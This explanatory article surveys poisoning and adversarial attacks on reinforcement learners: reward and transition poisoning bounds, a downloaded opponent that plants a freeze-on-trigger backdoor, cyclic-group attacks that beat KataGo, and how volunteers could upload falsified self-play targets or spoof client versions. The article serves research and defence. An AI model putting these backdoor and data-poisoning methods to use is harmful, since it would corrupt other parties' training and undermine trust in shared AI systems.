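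Attacks on transitions fail when every state gives the same reward, because sending the learner somewhere else doesn't change its average reward. When rewards differ, the attacker can find the state with the worst prospects under the target policy and make the non-target actions lead there more often. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that this works if those prospects are bad enough. They must be worse when the margin ε is larger or when travel between states takes longer under the target policy. In a simulation with four states, reward attacks worked at every margin from 0 to 1, while transition attacks became impossible above 0.85. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha and Radanovic, 2020) extends the analysis to an attacker who can change both rewards and transitions.

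The same methods work against a learner that gathers its own experience, provided that it makes serious mistakes less and less often. The attacker makes only the non-target actions look worse. As the learner abandons those actions, the attacker has less to change, and the average change per step falls towards zero. An attacker who also alters the target actions may have to keep making changes for as long as training lasts. As in the tree-search example, making unwanted actions look worse works better than making the target actions look better.

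### How large each change must be

An attacker may have to keep each change below some limit. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) derives two thresholds for such a limit. The victim is a Q-learner without a planner, which keeps a table of action values and corrects an entry after each step.

If every change stays below (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest gap in any state between the best action and the second-best, the learner eventually finds the true best policy. If the attacker can make changes larger than (1 + γ)/2 times the largest deficit of a target action, the attacker can make the learner adopt the target policy. In the two-state example, all the gaps are 1, so the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.95.

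The two thresholds are far apart. In this example, an attacker who fixes the reward changes in advance would need to change rewards by slightly more than 0.5, enough to lower the reward for staying to just below one half and raise the reward for moving to just above it. The safety guarantee covers changes only up to a tenth of that size. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good and bad actions differ widely in value, which raises both thresholds.

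Fixed changes can also be slow to take effect, because a learner that explores at random may need exponentially many steps in the number of states to reach the remote ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore give the attacker access to the learner's value table during training. The attacker uses rewards to guide the learner to one target state at a time, starting with the farthest, and teaches it the desired action there before moving to the next. The number of steps then grows only polynomially with the number of states. The method needs larger reward changes and works only if the attacker cares about just a few states.

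### Problems that resist poisoning

Reward attacks on a learner that uses a table always work if the changes can be as large as necessary, because the attacker can adjust each entry separately. Many learners instead describe each action by a list of features and estimate its reward as a weighted sum of those features. Changing one weight changes the estimated reward of every action with that feature.

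Suppose a learner chooses between a low, a medium and a high dose, and fits a straight line from dose to reward. If the doses are evenly spaced, its estimate for the medium dose is always the average of its estimates for the other two. No reward edit can therefore make this learner rate the medium dose strictly best, although one edit would be enough if it kept a separate estimate for each dose in a table.

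*When Can You Poison Rewards?* turns this idea into a general test for multi-step problems whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The test finds the largest margin ε* by which an attacker could make the target action best in every state the target policy visits. The attacker must leave the rewards of the target actions unchanged and keep the reward weights within a bound. The problem is attackable exactly when ε* is above zero. In the dose example ε* is 0, so that problem is not attackable.

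Here, a problem is "attackable" if an attacker can make the learner follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. This must hold for every learner whose average loss from suboptimal choices goes to zero. A problem therefore counts as robust if even one such learner resists attacks whose cost grows this slowly, though other learners might still be vulnerable. The proof uses a standard algorithm, LSVI-UCB, as the resistant learner.

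Limits on rewards can also protect a table. One case the test covers is a two-step problem from Rangi and colleagues, in which ε* is −0.1.

The test also predicted the results of attacks on three simulated control tasks: a two-legged running robot, a car on a hill and a pendulum. These tasks aren't linear, so the experimenters trained a network to produce features that made them approximately linear. The attacker's aims included making the robot run backwards. Attacks succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent of cases where the test classified a learned version as attackable, depending on the task and the measure of success, and failed in 88 to 95 per cent of cases where it classified one as robust.

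Different training runs on the same task produced different features, and some of the resulting versions were attackable according to the test while others were robust. So robustness in these experiments depended on how the network represented the task as well as on the task itself. The theorem gives no guarantee for the original nonlinear version.

### Changing only a partner

Rewards and transitions also depend on the other agents in an environment. An attacker who controls one of these agents can change the problem the victim faces without changing the environment's rules. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study a victim that learns its best response to a partner. The attacker changes the partner's behaviour during training and is penalised according to how far it departs from the partner's usual behaviour.

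In their one-step example, the partner plays *a* or *b*, and the victim can play *a*, *b* or nothing. The victim gets 1 for matching the partner, 0 for a mismatch, and a fixed amount r between 0 and 1 for doing nothing. The partner normally plays *a*, so the victim should play *a* too. The attacker wants the victim to do nothing.

If the partner plays *a* with probability p, playing *a* is worth p to the victim and playing *b* is worth 1 − p. At least one of these is 0.5 or more, so the attack is possible only if r is at least 0.5 + ε, and then only if the partner randomises. With r = 0.6 and ε = 0.05, the smallest change that works is to set p = 0.55. This shifts each of the partner's two probabilities by 0.45, for a total change of 0.9. With r = 0.4, the attack fails whatever the partner does. An attacker who could edit rewards would raise r to 1 + ε.

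In larger problems, it can be hard even to tell whether an attack exists. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that this question is NP-hard, so no known algorithm answers it efficiently in every case. The partner's behaviour affects both the victim's rewards and how often the victim visits each state, and the two effects multiply.

Any successful attack costs at least

(1 − γ)/2 · max χ₀ / (max|R| + γ · max|V|)

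where χ₀ is the required change from Rakhsha and colleagues, adapted to the usual partner and with no margin. R stands for the victim's rewards and V for its state values under the target policy with the usual partner.

An upper bound holds in a simpler case, in which the partner can't influence the next state and the victim's target policy keeps visiting every state. An attack exists there if some partner behaviour makes the target policy better than all its neighbours by at least ε. Its cost is at most

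2 · max[ χ / (χ* + χ) ] · |S|^(1/p)

Here χ includes the margin ε, and χ* is the margin that remains when the partner behaves as favourably as possible for the attacker. |S| is the number of states, and p now sets how the cost adds up across states. For the one-step example with r = 0.6, the lower bound is 0.2, the upper bound is 1.8, and the actual value is 0.9.

Mohammadi and colleagues also tested how attacks depend on the quality of the victim's learning. In a navigation task and a stock-keeping task, forcing the target policy became harder when they assumed a less exact learner. Such a learner may settle for a policy that is nearly as good as the target, so the attacker has to make the target better than the other policies by a larger margin. Attacks also became harder when the attacker controlled the partner only part of the time.

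### A backdoor planted by an opponent

Developers often download trained agents for their own learners to practise against. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) use such an agent to plant a backdoor in a learner that trains against it in two-player Atari games. The malicious opponent sees only what any player would see and makes only legal moves. It has no access to the victim's observations, rewards, weights or training code.

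During training, the opponent works in four stages:

1. It usually plays to win.
2. Every so often it performs the trigger, which is four steps of doing nothing.
3. It watches the victim's next moves. A detector, trained beforehand, infers the victim's actions from the changes on the screen.
4. If the victim responds with the backdoor behaviour, for example by also doing nothing for four steps, the opponent starts to lose on purpose. Once it has given away a set amount of reward, it goes back to playing to win.

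Every reward in this process is real. The victim correctly learns that freezing after the trigger earns reward against this opponent. The damage comes later, when another opponent performs the trigger and then exploits the pause instead of rewarding it.

The 2026 conference abstract of *Fox in the Henhouse* reports a peak success rate above 90 per cent and an 80 per cent loss of return from 3 per cent corrupted data. The 3 per cent is the probability of injecting a trigger during training, so it does not count the deliberate losing that follows a successful trigger. Results varied widely between games and learners. In the table, PPO and DQN are common learning algorithms, and an LSTM is a network with a memory of earlier steps.

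| Game and victim | Triggers that worked | Return, no triggers | Return, triggers in 10% of steps | Return, triggers in 30% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN without memory | 31% | 13.0 | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| Pong, PPO with LSTM | 48% | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Surround, PPO with LSTM | 83% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Boxing, PPO with LSTM | 91% | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |

Losses above 80 per cent occurred only when triggers took up 30 per cent of the steps in a test game, a frequency that a watchful person might well notice. In Boxing, triggers in 10 per cent of steps reduced the return by 18 per cent. The attack also had side effects in some cases. For PPO without memory in Pong, the return against an opponent that used no triggers fell from 18.9 after clean training to 15.3 after poisoned training.

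Even so, the backdoor was hard to remove. After 128,000 further training steps against normal opponents in Surround, the trigger still worked 69.5 per cent of the time, down from 83.2. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can't yet supply the opponent as an ordinary neural network alone, because the opponent has to keep track of its reward and switch between behaviours.

### From exact planners to tree search

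The victims in these proofs and experiments either plan exactly or learn without a planner. None trains a network on the output of a tree search. The results show that false rewards can lead an intact planner to a policy the attacker chose, but they don't cover how the planner's output affects the network, or how the network then affects the next search.

The logic carries over. Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker doesn't need to know how the planner works, only that it optimises, and a good tree search does so approximately. A Go project with corrupted scoring code would therefore be vulnerable to the attack. Unlike the bias in the rented evaluator, this fault would show up if someone compared the scoring code with the rules.

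An approximate planner is harder to attack. If a search can misjudge each action's value by up to 0.2, it may still prefer another action to the attacker's when the margin between them is 0.4 or less. In the two-state example, the smallest attack that achieves a margin of ε has size 1 + ε, so a margin of 0.4 requires an attack of size 1.4, compared with just over 1 against an exact planner. That increase is modest, but there is no theorem for how it grows in a large game, where the error depends on the network, the position and the number of simulations.

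Scale is a more serious obstacle. The attacker's optimisation problem has a condition for every non-target action in every state, and Go has far too many positions to list. The linear theory can handle large problems by using features, but it assumes they stay fixed. AlphaZero's network changes its features throughout training, so an attack that would fail early on might work later. The theorems about learners that gather their own experience also assume that serious mistakes become rare, and there is no general proof of this for large neural networks.

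Secrecy about the algorithm offers less protection. AlphaZero's method and the rules of chess are public, so an attacker already knows much of what the theorems require. The attacker mainly lacks the network's current weights and the games that the project will generate.

The partner attacks can't directly affect pure self-play, but a project that added downloaded opponents to its training games would be exposed. AlphaZero's search uses the learner's own network for both sides, so at first it wouldn't account for an opponent that loses on purpose. But the wins would enter the value targets, so the network would learn to overrate positions that follow the trigger, and later searches would too. The attack would work only if the network could recognise the trigger from its input, and nobody appears to have tried it.

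MuZero comes closest to the learner that Ma and colleagues attack because it learns a world model. But it stores that model in a neural network instead of a table, so correcting or corrupting one record can change its predictions for many other situations. Their bounds on how much an attacker must change the rewards therefore don't apply directly, since they depend on how many records the learner has for each action in each state.

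## Go programs that misjudge circular groups

Amateur Go players can beat programs that play far better than any human if they know how to exploit the programs' misjudgment of circular groups. The attack targets a finished program whose weights no longer change, so the opponent cannot affect its training and the attack is not poisoning. The weakness is still relevant to poisoning because it is a false value estimate that the program's search usually fails to correct and that years of self-play did not remove. Nobody planted this error, but a planted one would have to survive the same search and self-play.

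### What a circular group is

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. When two groups surround each other and neither has two eyes, the one with more liberties usually captures the other.

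A circular group loops round and connects to itself, often with a few enemy stones trapped in the middle, whereas most groups branch like a tree. It is captured like any other group, when the opponent has filled its liberties, and it may be large enough for its capture to decide the game.

*Adversarial policies in Go*, a website with annotated games, describes how an attack unfolds. The attacker lets the program surround some stones that look dead. In one game, the attacker started using these stones at move 74 to set up an encirclement. Over the next hundred or more moves, the attacker slowly closed in on the program's stones, which by then formed a ring, and the program missed all of its many chances to save them.

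### An adversary trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found the attack by training an adversary program to beat KataGo. They used AlphaZero's training loop. Their main change, which they call victim-play, is that the adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learns only from its own moves. When the adversary searches, it selects branches in the usual way at its own turns, but at KataGo's turns it draws moves from KataGo's policy network. The attacker must therefore be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but doesn't need to see the weights.

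The adversary began with random weights and would have lost every game to a strong opponent, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early version of KataGo. They moved to a stronger version each time its win rate passed a threshold. Once it could beat the latest network, they gradually increased the amount of search that network used.

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary's stray stones still cancelled KataGo's territory under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, and this adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games. When they repeated the training against the protected version, they got the cyclic adversary, which attacks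 circular groups.

In the table, visits measure how much KataGo searched per move and correspond roughly to simulations. The adversary always used 600.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | no | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | no | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | no | 50 | 72% |

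KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, it needs more than an hour for each move, even on high-end consumer hardware. Search helps, but few users could run that much of it.

Training the cyclic adversary took about 2,200 days of computing on a V100 graphics chip, or 14 per cent of the computation used to train the KataGo network it beat. Amateurs beat the adversary, which is the best evidence that it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific flaw rather than by playing better.

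For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's value estimate puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent. The estimate then collapses, often a single move before the circular group is captured. As in the worked example, extra simulations probably don't help if they all end in overrated positions, before reaching the capture or getting close to it.

If such a position came up in self-play, the policy target would probably not reflect the danger either, since AlphaZero's 800 simulations are far fewer than the 4,096 visits that failed here. But Wang and colleagues measured match results and did not examine how training on these searches would affect a learner.

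### Other Go programs

The adversary also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without training against either. These rates are low, but even a few wins are remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's.

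The attack transferred much better when people played it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, though a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched with 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

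So the error isn't specific to one training run. These programs share a training method and, as far as anyone outside the closed projects can tell, a type of network. For a while, both were plausible causes.

### Two meaningless stones

The two-stone attack in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* works differently. It misled KataGo's 50-simulation search in 58 per cent of the AlphaGo Zero games tested. The added stones had to be meaningless, changing the player's chance of winning by no more than a pass would, within a small tolerance. They also had to be inside territory that one side already held, where people can easily see that they are irrelevant. In one example, KataGo rescued four of its own stones and missed the capture of a larger enemy group. Amateur players checked the attack's results and confirmed an obviously inferior move in 90 per cent of them.

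In that example, the problem was the policy rather than the value estimate. The network gave the correct move such a low prior that 50 simulations weren't enough for the search to identify it as good.

Longer searches seem to have the same trouble. The experimenters used an "examiner", a strong program that searched with 800 simulations, to decide which positions really were equivalent. They found that the examiner could also blunder on the altered position, so they made it consider the move that had been best before the stones appeared, a hint that a self-play search doesn't get. Wang and colleagues also cite an attack by Timbers and colleagues that won 65 per cent of games against a replica of AlphaZero using 800 visits.

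Wang and colleagues doubt that the two-stone positions are realistic. KataGo's network takes the recent moves as input along with the board, and the added stones imply that KataGo has just played a pointless move, which it would seldom do. The objection weakens the study as evidence about self-play, where such positions might rarely occur. It doesn't apply to the cyclic attack, in which KataGo chooses all its own moves.

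### Why self-play did not remove the error

Game results correct a false value estimate only when self-play reaches the position and one side exploits the mistake. Neither condition seems to have been met for circular groups.

The best-known explanation is a hypothesis from David Wu, KataGo's creator and main developer. *Adversarial policies in Go* credits Wu with the suggestion that programs struggle to judge groups that form a cycle, and *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) also attributes the explanation to KataGo's developer. Wu put his confidence in its broad outline at more than 70 per cent.

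KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points, so information about a distant part of a group has to cross the board one step per layer. Wu suspects that the network learned to count liberties by passing a running total along the stones, with each stone adding the liberties it touches.

If a chain of 20 stones has five liberties, a network that adds them up from one end to the other counts each once and gets 5. If the same stones form a ring, the count has no end at which to stop, so it reaches 5 after one lap, 10 after two and 15 after three. In a race against an enemy group with eight liberties, the ring will lose, but after the second lap the network's count of 10 makes it appear to be winning. To avoid this error, the network would have to track which liberties it had already counted, which is harder to learn and uses more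 of its capacity.

Wu's main evidence is that the misjudgement disappears when he edits a position to break the ring, even if the trapped stones stay surrounded. KataGo copes well with other problems in which liberties lie inside a group, but this doesn't count against his explanation, because those groups don't join up with themselves. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal signals for two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The signals were much alike up to layer 25, then differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. This shows that the network responds to the ring at that point, but not that it is counting liberties there.

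The other half of the hypothesis is that miscounting a ring's liberties rarely matters in the training games. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. In professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. Even then, the ring often survives for other reasons, so a network that miscounts its liberties still predicts the right outcome. Training therefore applies almost no penalty for double-counting the liberties of rings, and a better method would improve the network's results very little.

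Self-play won't necessarily supply the missing cases. Tseng and colleagues suggest a program that plays only itself faces an opponent of equal strength that evaluates positions the same way, so it may explore too little and settle into habits that neither side challenges.

The attack that beat the latest KataGo network also did well against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, though not against a much earlier one. The remaining three quarters of the training evidently did not fix the weakness.

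Wu attributes the error more to missing examples than to false ones. But whenever a circular group did appear in self-play, the search may well have misjudged it and stored a bad policy target. Nobody has reported how often this happened, so it isn't clear whether self-play only failed to correct the error or also reinforced it. Either way, a false value for positions that self-play rarely visits does little damage until an opponent steers a game towards those positions, as the cyclic adversary does.

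### Starting games in the middle of the fight

If rarity was the problem, the obvious fix was to train on more of these positions. In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's public training run, for which volunteers generate the games, so that 0.08 per cent of self-play games began with a cyclic attack already under way. Go players online found further examples, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. The other games started normally, to preserve KataGo's ordinary strength.

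Within about two months, Wu saw both the policy and the value estimates change dramatically for many of these positions, and the predictions were still improving with each new network. In one position that players followed over three successive networks, the probability of the correct move rose from 2 to 7.8 per cent. This is still low, but the search uses this probability as the move's prior, so the move's exploration bonus also nearly quadrupled.

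The original adversary soon stopped winning. It lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023, even when KataGo searched with only 32 visits. The training had also changed the network in the same layer-26 channels that had responded to the ring.

Wu took the quick improvement as further support for his estimate, because ordinary self-play must have contained far fewer useful examples than the small share he had added. That seems right, though the two shares aren't strictly comparable, since the program probably learns more about the fight from a game that starts in the middle of it than from an ordinary game in which a ring happens to form.

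The repair did not extend far beyond the attack it was based on. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary for about 1,150 more GPU-days against the repaired networks. The adversary then won 47 per cent of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 17.5 per cent of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still attacked circular groups, but in a slightly different way. *Early adversarial training*, the project's own page on the repair, calls the repair partially successful.

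### Stronger defences and new attacks

Tseng and colleagues tested whether more extensive defences would work better. They took later networks from KataGo's public run, which had trained on the special starting positions for longer. They also trained a network through nine rounds of attack and defence, and built a Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

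| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, from a tenth attack | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
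| Nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues say the December 2023 network needs at least 64 visits to play at a superhuman level.

In February 2024, between the two dates in the table, Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training data. The May 2024 network still lost most of its games to an adversary that built a bigger, more oblong ring.

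The nine rounds were meant to exhaust the possible attacks. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained the program against the latest adversary, which it faced in 18 per cent of its training games, and then trained the adversary against the improved program. The program learned quickly. It usually won more than 95 per cent of its games against the adversary it had just trained against, and it kept beating the earlier ones. But the next adversary typically found another ring that worked, with a different size, position or group of stones inside. Most people would barely notice these differences, and they don't make the ring any harder for a human to defend. Three of the nine new adversaries did relatively poorly against the program they were trained to beat. The last adversary could beat every version of the program, so Tseng and colleagues think those three had got stuck in training.

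The last adversary used 26 per cent as much computation as the program it attacked, and the separately trained one used less than 5 per cent. Both amounts are substantial, and the separately trained attack lost almost all its effectiveness once the program searched more. Across the nine rounds, finding weaknesses through attacks took 18 times as much computation as patching them.

Wu argued in reply to *Beyond the Board* that the particular ring an adversary settles on means little. Cyclic fights differ in the size of the ring, the size of its eye, the state of the stones inside, the liberties on each side and many other respects, so the number of combinations is enormous. Ordinary Go fights are just as varied, but self-play explores them well. The program's learning from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough to rings, which leaves many separate gaps, and an adversary can exploit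 any one of them.

The network corrected its estimates for the circular groups it encountered but kept making errors elsewhere, perhaps because the estimates came from a false rule that remained in place. Game results may therefore correct individual false values without correcting their source. A defender who found some of the positions affected by a poisoned evaluator and retrained on them might face the same difficulty.

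In the gift attack, the adversary sets up a position in which KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit, expecting to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group that KataGo had counted as dead survives. Wu found that the network's raw outputs didn't change when he changed the repetition rule. His best guess is that the network has learned to ignore the rule because it almost never matters, even for this shape. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so a longer search finds it more easily than it finds the capture of a ring.

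### Testing the blame on convolutional networks

The vision transformer tested the first half of Wu's hypothesis. A transformer layer can combine information from the whole board at once, so the network doesn't need to pass a count from stone to stone. If convolution alone caused the error, a transformer should not make it.

Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer for 563 GPU-days. It was weaker than KataGo with the same amount of search, but at 32,768 visits they judged it about as strong as top human players, and it won two of three games against professionals. The fine-tuned cyclic adversary still beat it in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had never played a transformer before, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. The transformer misjudged circular groups even on boards as small as 11 by 11.

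It also learned only from games that transformers had played, so it did not copy the error from KataGo's search results and must have acquired the error during its own training.

This rules out convolution as a necessary cause. It does not rule out the part of Wu's explanation about rare data, and a transformer might well learn some other shortcut that fails on rings. Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely remaining cause, but leave open whether deep learning more generally is a cause and whether a much deeper transformer would avoid the error. They also cite a network that combines the two designs, which was more robust on a set of cyclic positions but still vulnerable.

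On 29 July 2026, KataGo's developers released the first official version that supports transformer models. According to the KataGo training site, these models are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The developers also planned to switch the public run's self-play to transformers once enough volunteers had upgraded. Nobody appears to have published a test of the cyclic attack on the new networks.

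The 2025 result may not apply to these newer models, because they are stronger than the transformer Tseng and colleagues built and come from a project that had been training on cyclic positions for years. Their training may also have started differently. The first of them appeared while older models were still generating the run's self-play games. If they trained on those games, they learned from the older models' searches, including any that still misjudged a circular group.

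## Bad self-play data in volunteer-run Go and chess training

Volunteers generate KataGo's self-play games on their own computers because the project needs far more searches than its developers could afford to run. The Go program Leela Zero and its chess counterpart, Leela Chess Zero, used the same arrangement. Each volunteer installs a client program. At Leela Chess Zero, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, the client downloads the current network, plays games against itself and uploads them. A central server trains a new network on the games and sends it to the clients.

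The uploads contain search results as well as moves. *Selfplay training server* (Shawul, 2019) describes the format used by its author's small, newly opened chess server. For every game, the client sends an ordinary game record and a text file that lists the positions with a probability for each move, and these probabilities are the policy targets. Shawul mentions that someone could upload any existing game by giving probability 1 to each move played, so the server would accept targets that no search had produced.

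The server trains on targets computed by volunteers' machines, and the files it receives don't show how those machines arrived at them. A volunteer could manipulate the targets indirectly, by biasing the leaf evaluations and letting the search run normally, or directly, by editing the finished probabilities. In both cases, the server receives a well-formed file of plausible numbers.

### Leela Chess Zero in May 2018

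In early May 2018, Leela Chess Zero began to get weaker. In *Lczero stalled in progress?*, Flesher (2018) asked other chess enthusiasts why, and one posted a position in which the program did not capture an undefended queen. Network 242 had given the capture a probability of 91.7 per cent. The next three networks gave it 17.8, 14.4 and 0.83 per cent. The project was producing about six networks a day, so the change took roughly half a day. If the program received only the position, without the moves that led to it, it still captured the queen.

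The developers soon discovered a mismatch between playing and training, which they describe in Leela Chess Zero's *Large Elo fluctuations starting from ID253* (2018). The network takes in a position as a stack of input planes, each a grid with one number per square. One plane counts the moves since the last capture or pawn move, because a player can claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without either. Another is all 1s, which helps the network locate the edge of the board. The training code filled both planes, but the playing program did not use them.

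So the volunteers' searches ran the network on inputs that differed from those it had trained on. The search code worked correctly, but any resulting errors in the leaf evaluations affected the visit counts, which the clients uploaded as policy targets. The fault was unintentional, but it entered at the same point as the bias in the rented Go server. Measuring the network's accuracy on the training server would not have exposed the problem, because the training code there filled both planes.

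Version 0.10 of the program fixed the mismatch. Strength jumped for one training cycle and then began to fall again.

The developers came to blame overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that hold for new ones. Volunteers were producing about 160,000 games a day with about 135 positions each, or 21.6 million positions. The server trained six networks a day on 51.2 million positions each, so it used each position about 14 times on average. The developers thought once or slightly less would be ideal. All the positions in a game share one result, so a network trained on them many times can learn to recognise the game and reproduce its result.

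To limit the damage, the developers lowered the weight of the value term in the loss to 0.25. Strength started to rise immediately, and by 14 May the improvement had lasted four training cycles.

### Bad targets or bad training

The developers concluded that overfitting had done more harm than the missing planes. Strength kept falling for about sixteen networks after version 0.10 came out and recovered as soon as they changed the value weight. They also noted that the mismatch had been in the code since version 0.5, well before the decline.

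This timing doesn't fully rule out the missing planes as a cause. Training sixteen networks took less than three days, so the trainer was probably still drawing on games from before the fix. One developer proposed going back to an earlier network and letting version 0.10 refill the stock of games before training resumed. A lower value weight would also reduce the harm from misleading game results, which a faulty search can produce by choosing bad moves.

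Overfitting also doesn't explain why the trouble started in May, since the program had long gained strength while reusing positions. A participant in Flesher's thread pointed out that the problems began on 3 May, when version 0.8 came out with about 100 code changes. That version lowered the search's exploration constant c from 0.85 to 0.6, which cuts every move's exploration bonus by 29 per cent. At a prior of 0.83 per cent, an unvisited move's bonus after 800 simulations would be 0.14 instead of 0.20. The search would then take longer to find a queen capture that the network had underrated.

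Overfitting was probably the main cause, but the developers changed several settings within days on one public run and did not report a run with only one of the faults. Bad targets and bad training are hard to tell apart from outside because both produce a weaker player. In a self-play loop, each can lead to the other. An overfitted network misjudges new positions, the next searches use those misjudgements at their leaves, and the clients upload the results as training targets.

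Overfitting can be detected by holding some games back from training and comparing the network's loss on them with its loss on the training games. A network that memorises does much better on the games it has trained on. In May 2018, the project had not kept the two sets properly apart. In July, *Dubslow's analysis of Test 10 problems* found that, on a later run, a gap between the two losses had opened near the start while the program kept getting stronger. The training loss jumped whenever new games arrived and then fell steeply, which Dubslow reads as a sign of memorising. The trainer had been using each position only about once, close to the rate that the developers had called ideal in May. Dubslow proposed roughly halving that rate.

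Comparing a network's performance on training games and held-back games can't reveal false targets, because both sets come from the same volunteers. A network that had learned a systematic error perfectly would do well on both.

Comparing two playing programs is a better way to catch a fault like the missing planes. After the Leela Chess Zero developers fixed the older of their two programs, it gave nearly identical network outputs and search results to the newer one. They concluded that no major bugs remained, unless both programs had the same ones.

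On 19 May they decided not to go back to an earlier network. They also planned to train a larger network on the existing games, which presumably included some from the faulty version. Developers may not want to throw away data that volunteers have spent days producing, even after finding a fault.

### Wrong uploads

SAI, the Go project whose network Shen and Xia later poisoned, requires volunteers to create accounts. Its developers say they want to be able to contact people who upload wrong data "for any reason", and that such uploads sometimes happened at Leela Zero. Leela Zero's client needed no account. It connected to the server automatically and uploaded the results after each game.

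No first-hand account of these uploads seems to be public. SAI's remark is good evidence that bad data reached Leela Zero, but it does not show whether anyone sent it on purpose, how much there was or whether it affected the network.

Within hours of Shawul announcing the chess server, another programmer asked what would stop malicious contributors from submitting random junk. Shawul called this a big problem and said the only remedy for the time being was to restart training from the point where things had gone wrong. That works only if someone can tell when the bad data began, which is hard if the network declines slowly or misjudges only rare positions. Shawul later added accounts and a website where anyone could download the training data.

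Volunteers can also produce wrong numbers without knowing it. The owner of one graphics card reported in *Radeon RX 5700 XT absolutely useless* that Leela Zero and KataGo both crashed within seconds because of invalid mathematical results. A crash keeps the bad numbers off the server, but the same owner said these cards also sent bad data to SETI@home, a volunteer project that analysed radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life.

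### KataGo's contributors and faults

By November 2026, 1,520 people had contributed to KataGo's public run, which had collected 5.4 billion rows of training data, each holding one position and its targets. In one week, a single contributor supplied about 9.0 million of the 23.7 million new rows, or 38 per cent. Nothing suggests that those rows were faulty, but a project can come to depend heavily on one person's machines.

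In the two-move example, poisoning raised the share of visits to B, the worse move, from 18 to 71 per cent. If 38 per cent of the targets for such a position were poisoned and the learner fitted the average exactly, B's prior would be 38 per cent, about twice the clean figure. In practice the effect would be smaller, because the trainer also draws on older rows.

A volunteer who supplies only a small share of the data could still do damage by concentrating on rare positions, where there is little honest data to outweigh false targets. Starting a tiny share of games from special positions was enough to shift KataGo's estimates for circular groups.

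KataGo's known faults have come from its own software. In *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, a user quotes the developers as saying they released version 1.8.2 to fix an issue that they believed was limiting the diversity of self-play games. The release did not change the playing engine. Comparing volunteers' games with one another won't reveal a fault that all contributors share.

Later, some volunteers' clients crashed in games with extreme komi (the points White gets to make up for Black's first move) because the network's policy output contained infinite or undefined numbers. KataGo's developers suspected that values inside the network sometimes became extremely large, so in version 1.16.1 they rescaled the weights to keep these values smaller. A bug in the new calculations broke the program for people using Metal, Apple's graphics software, and version 1.16.2 fixed the bug.

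The developers announced version 1.16.2 in June 2025 as a way to reduce both crashes and biased data. Crashes can bias the data even if no client uploads a false number. If games with extreme komi crash more often, fewer of them reach the server, and the network learns less about them.

### What the checks would miss

KataGo and Leela Chess Zero's *lczero client* both require volunteers to have accounts. Accounts let the developers trace bad data to a contributor but don't help them detect it. One person may be able to open several accounts and spread false data among them. SAI's developers warn volunteers that its client sends passwords unencrypted, so someone who intercepted a password could upload data under another person's name.

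KataGo's server also refuses data from retired versions of the client. This keeps out data affected by known bugs, but not by undiscovered ones. Someone who modifies the client could probably make it report a current version number.

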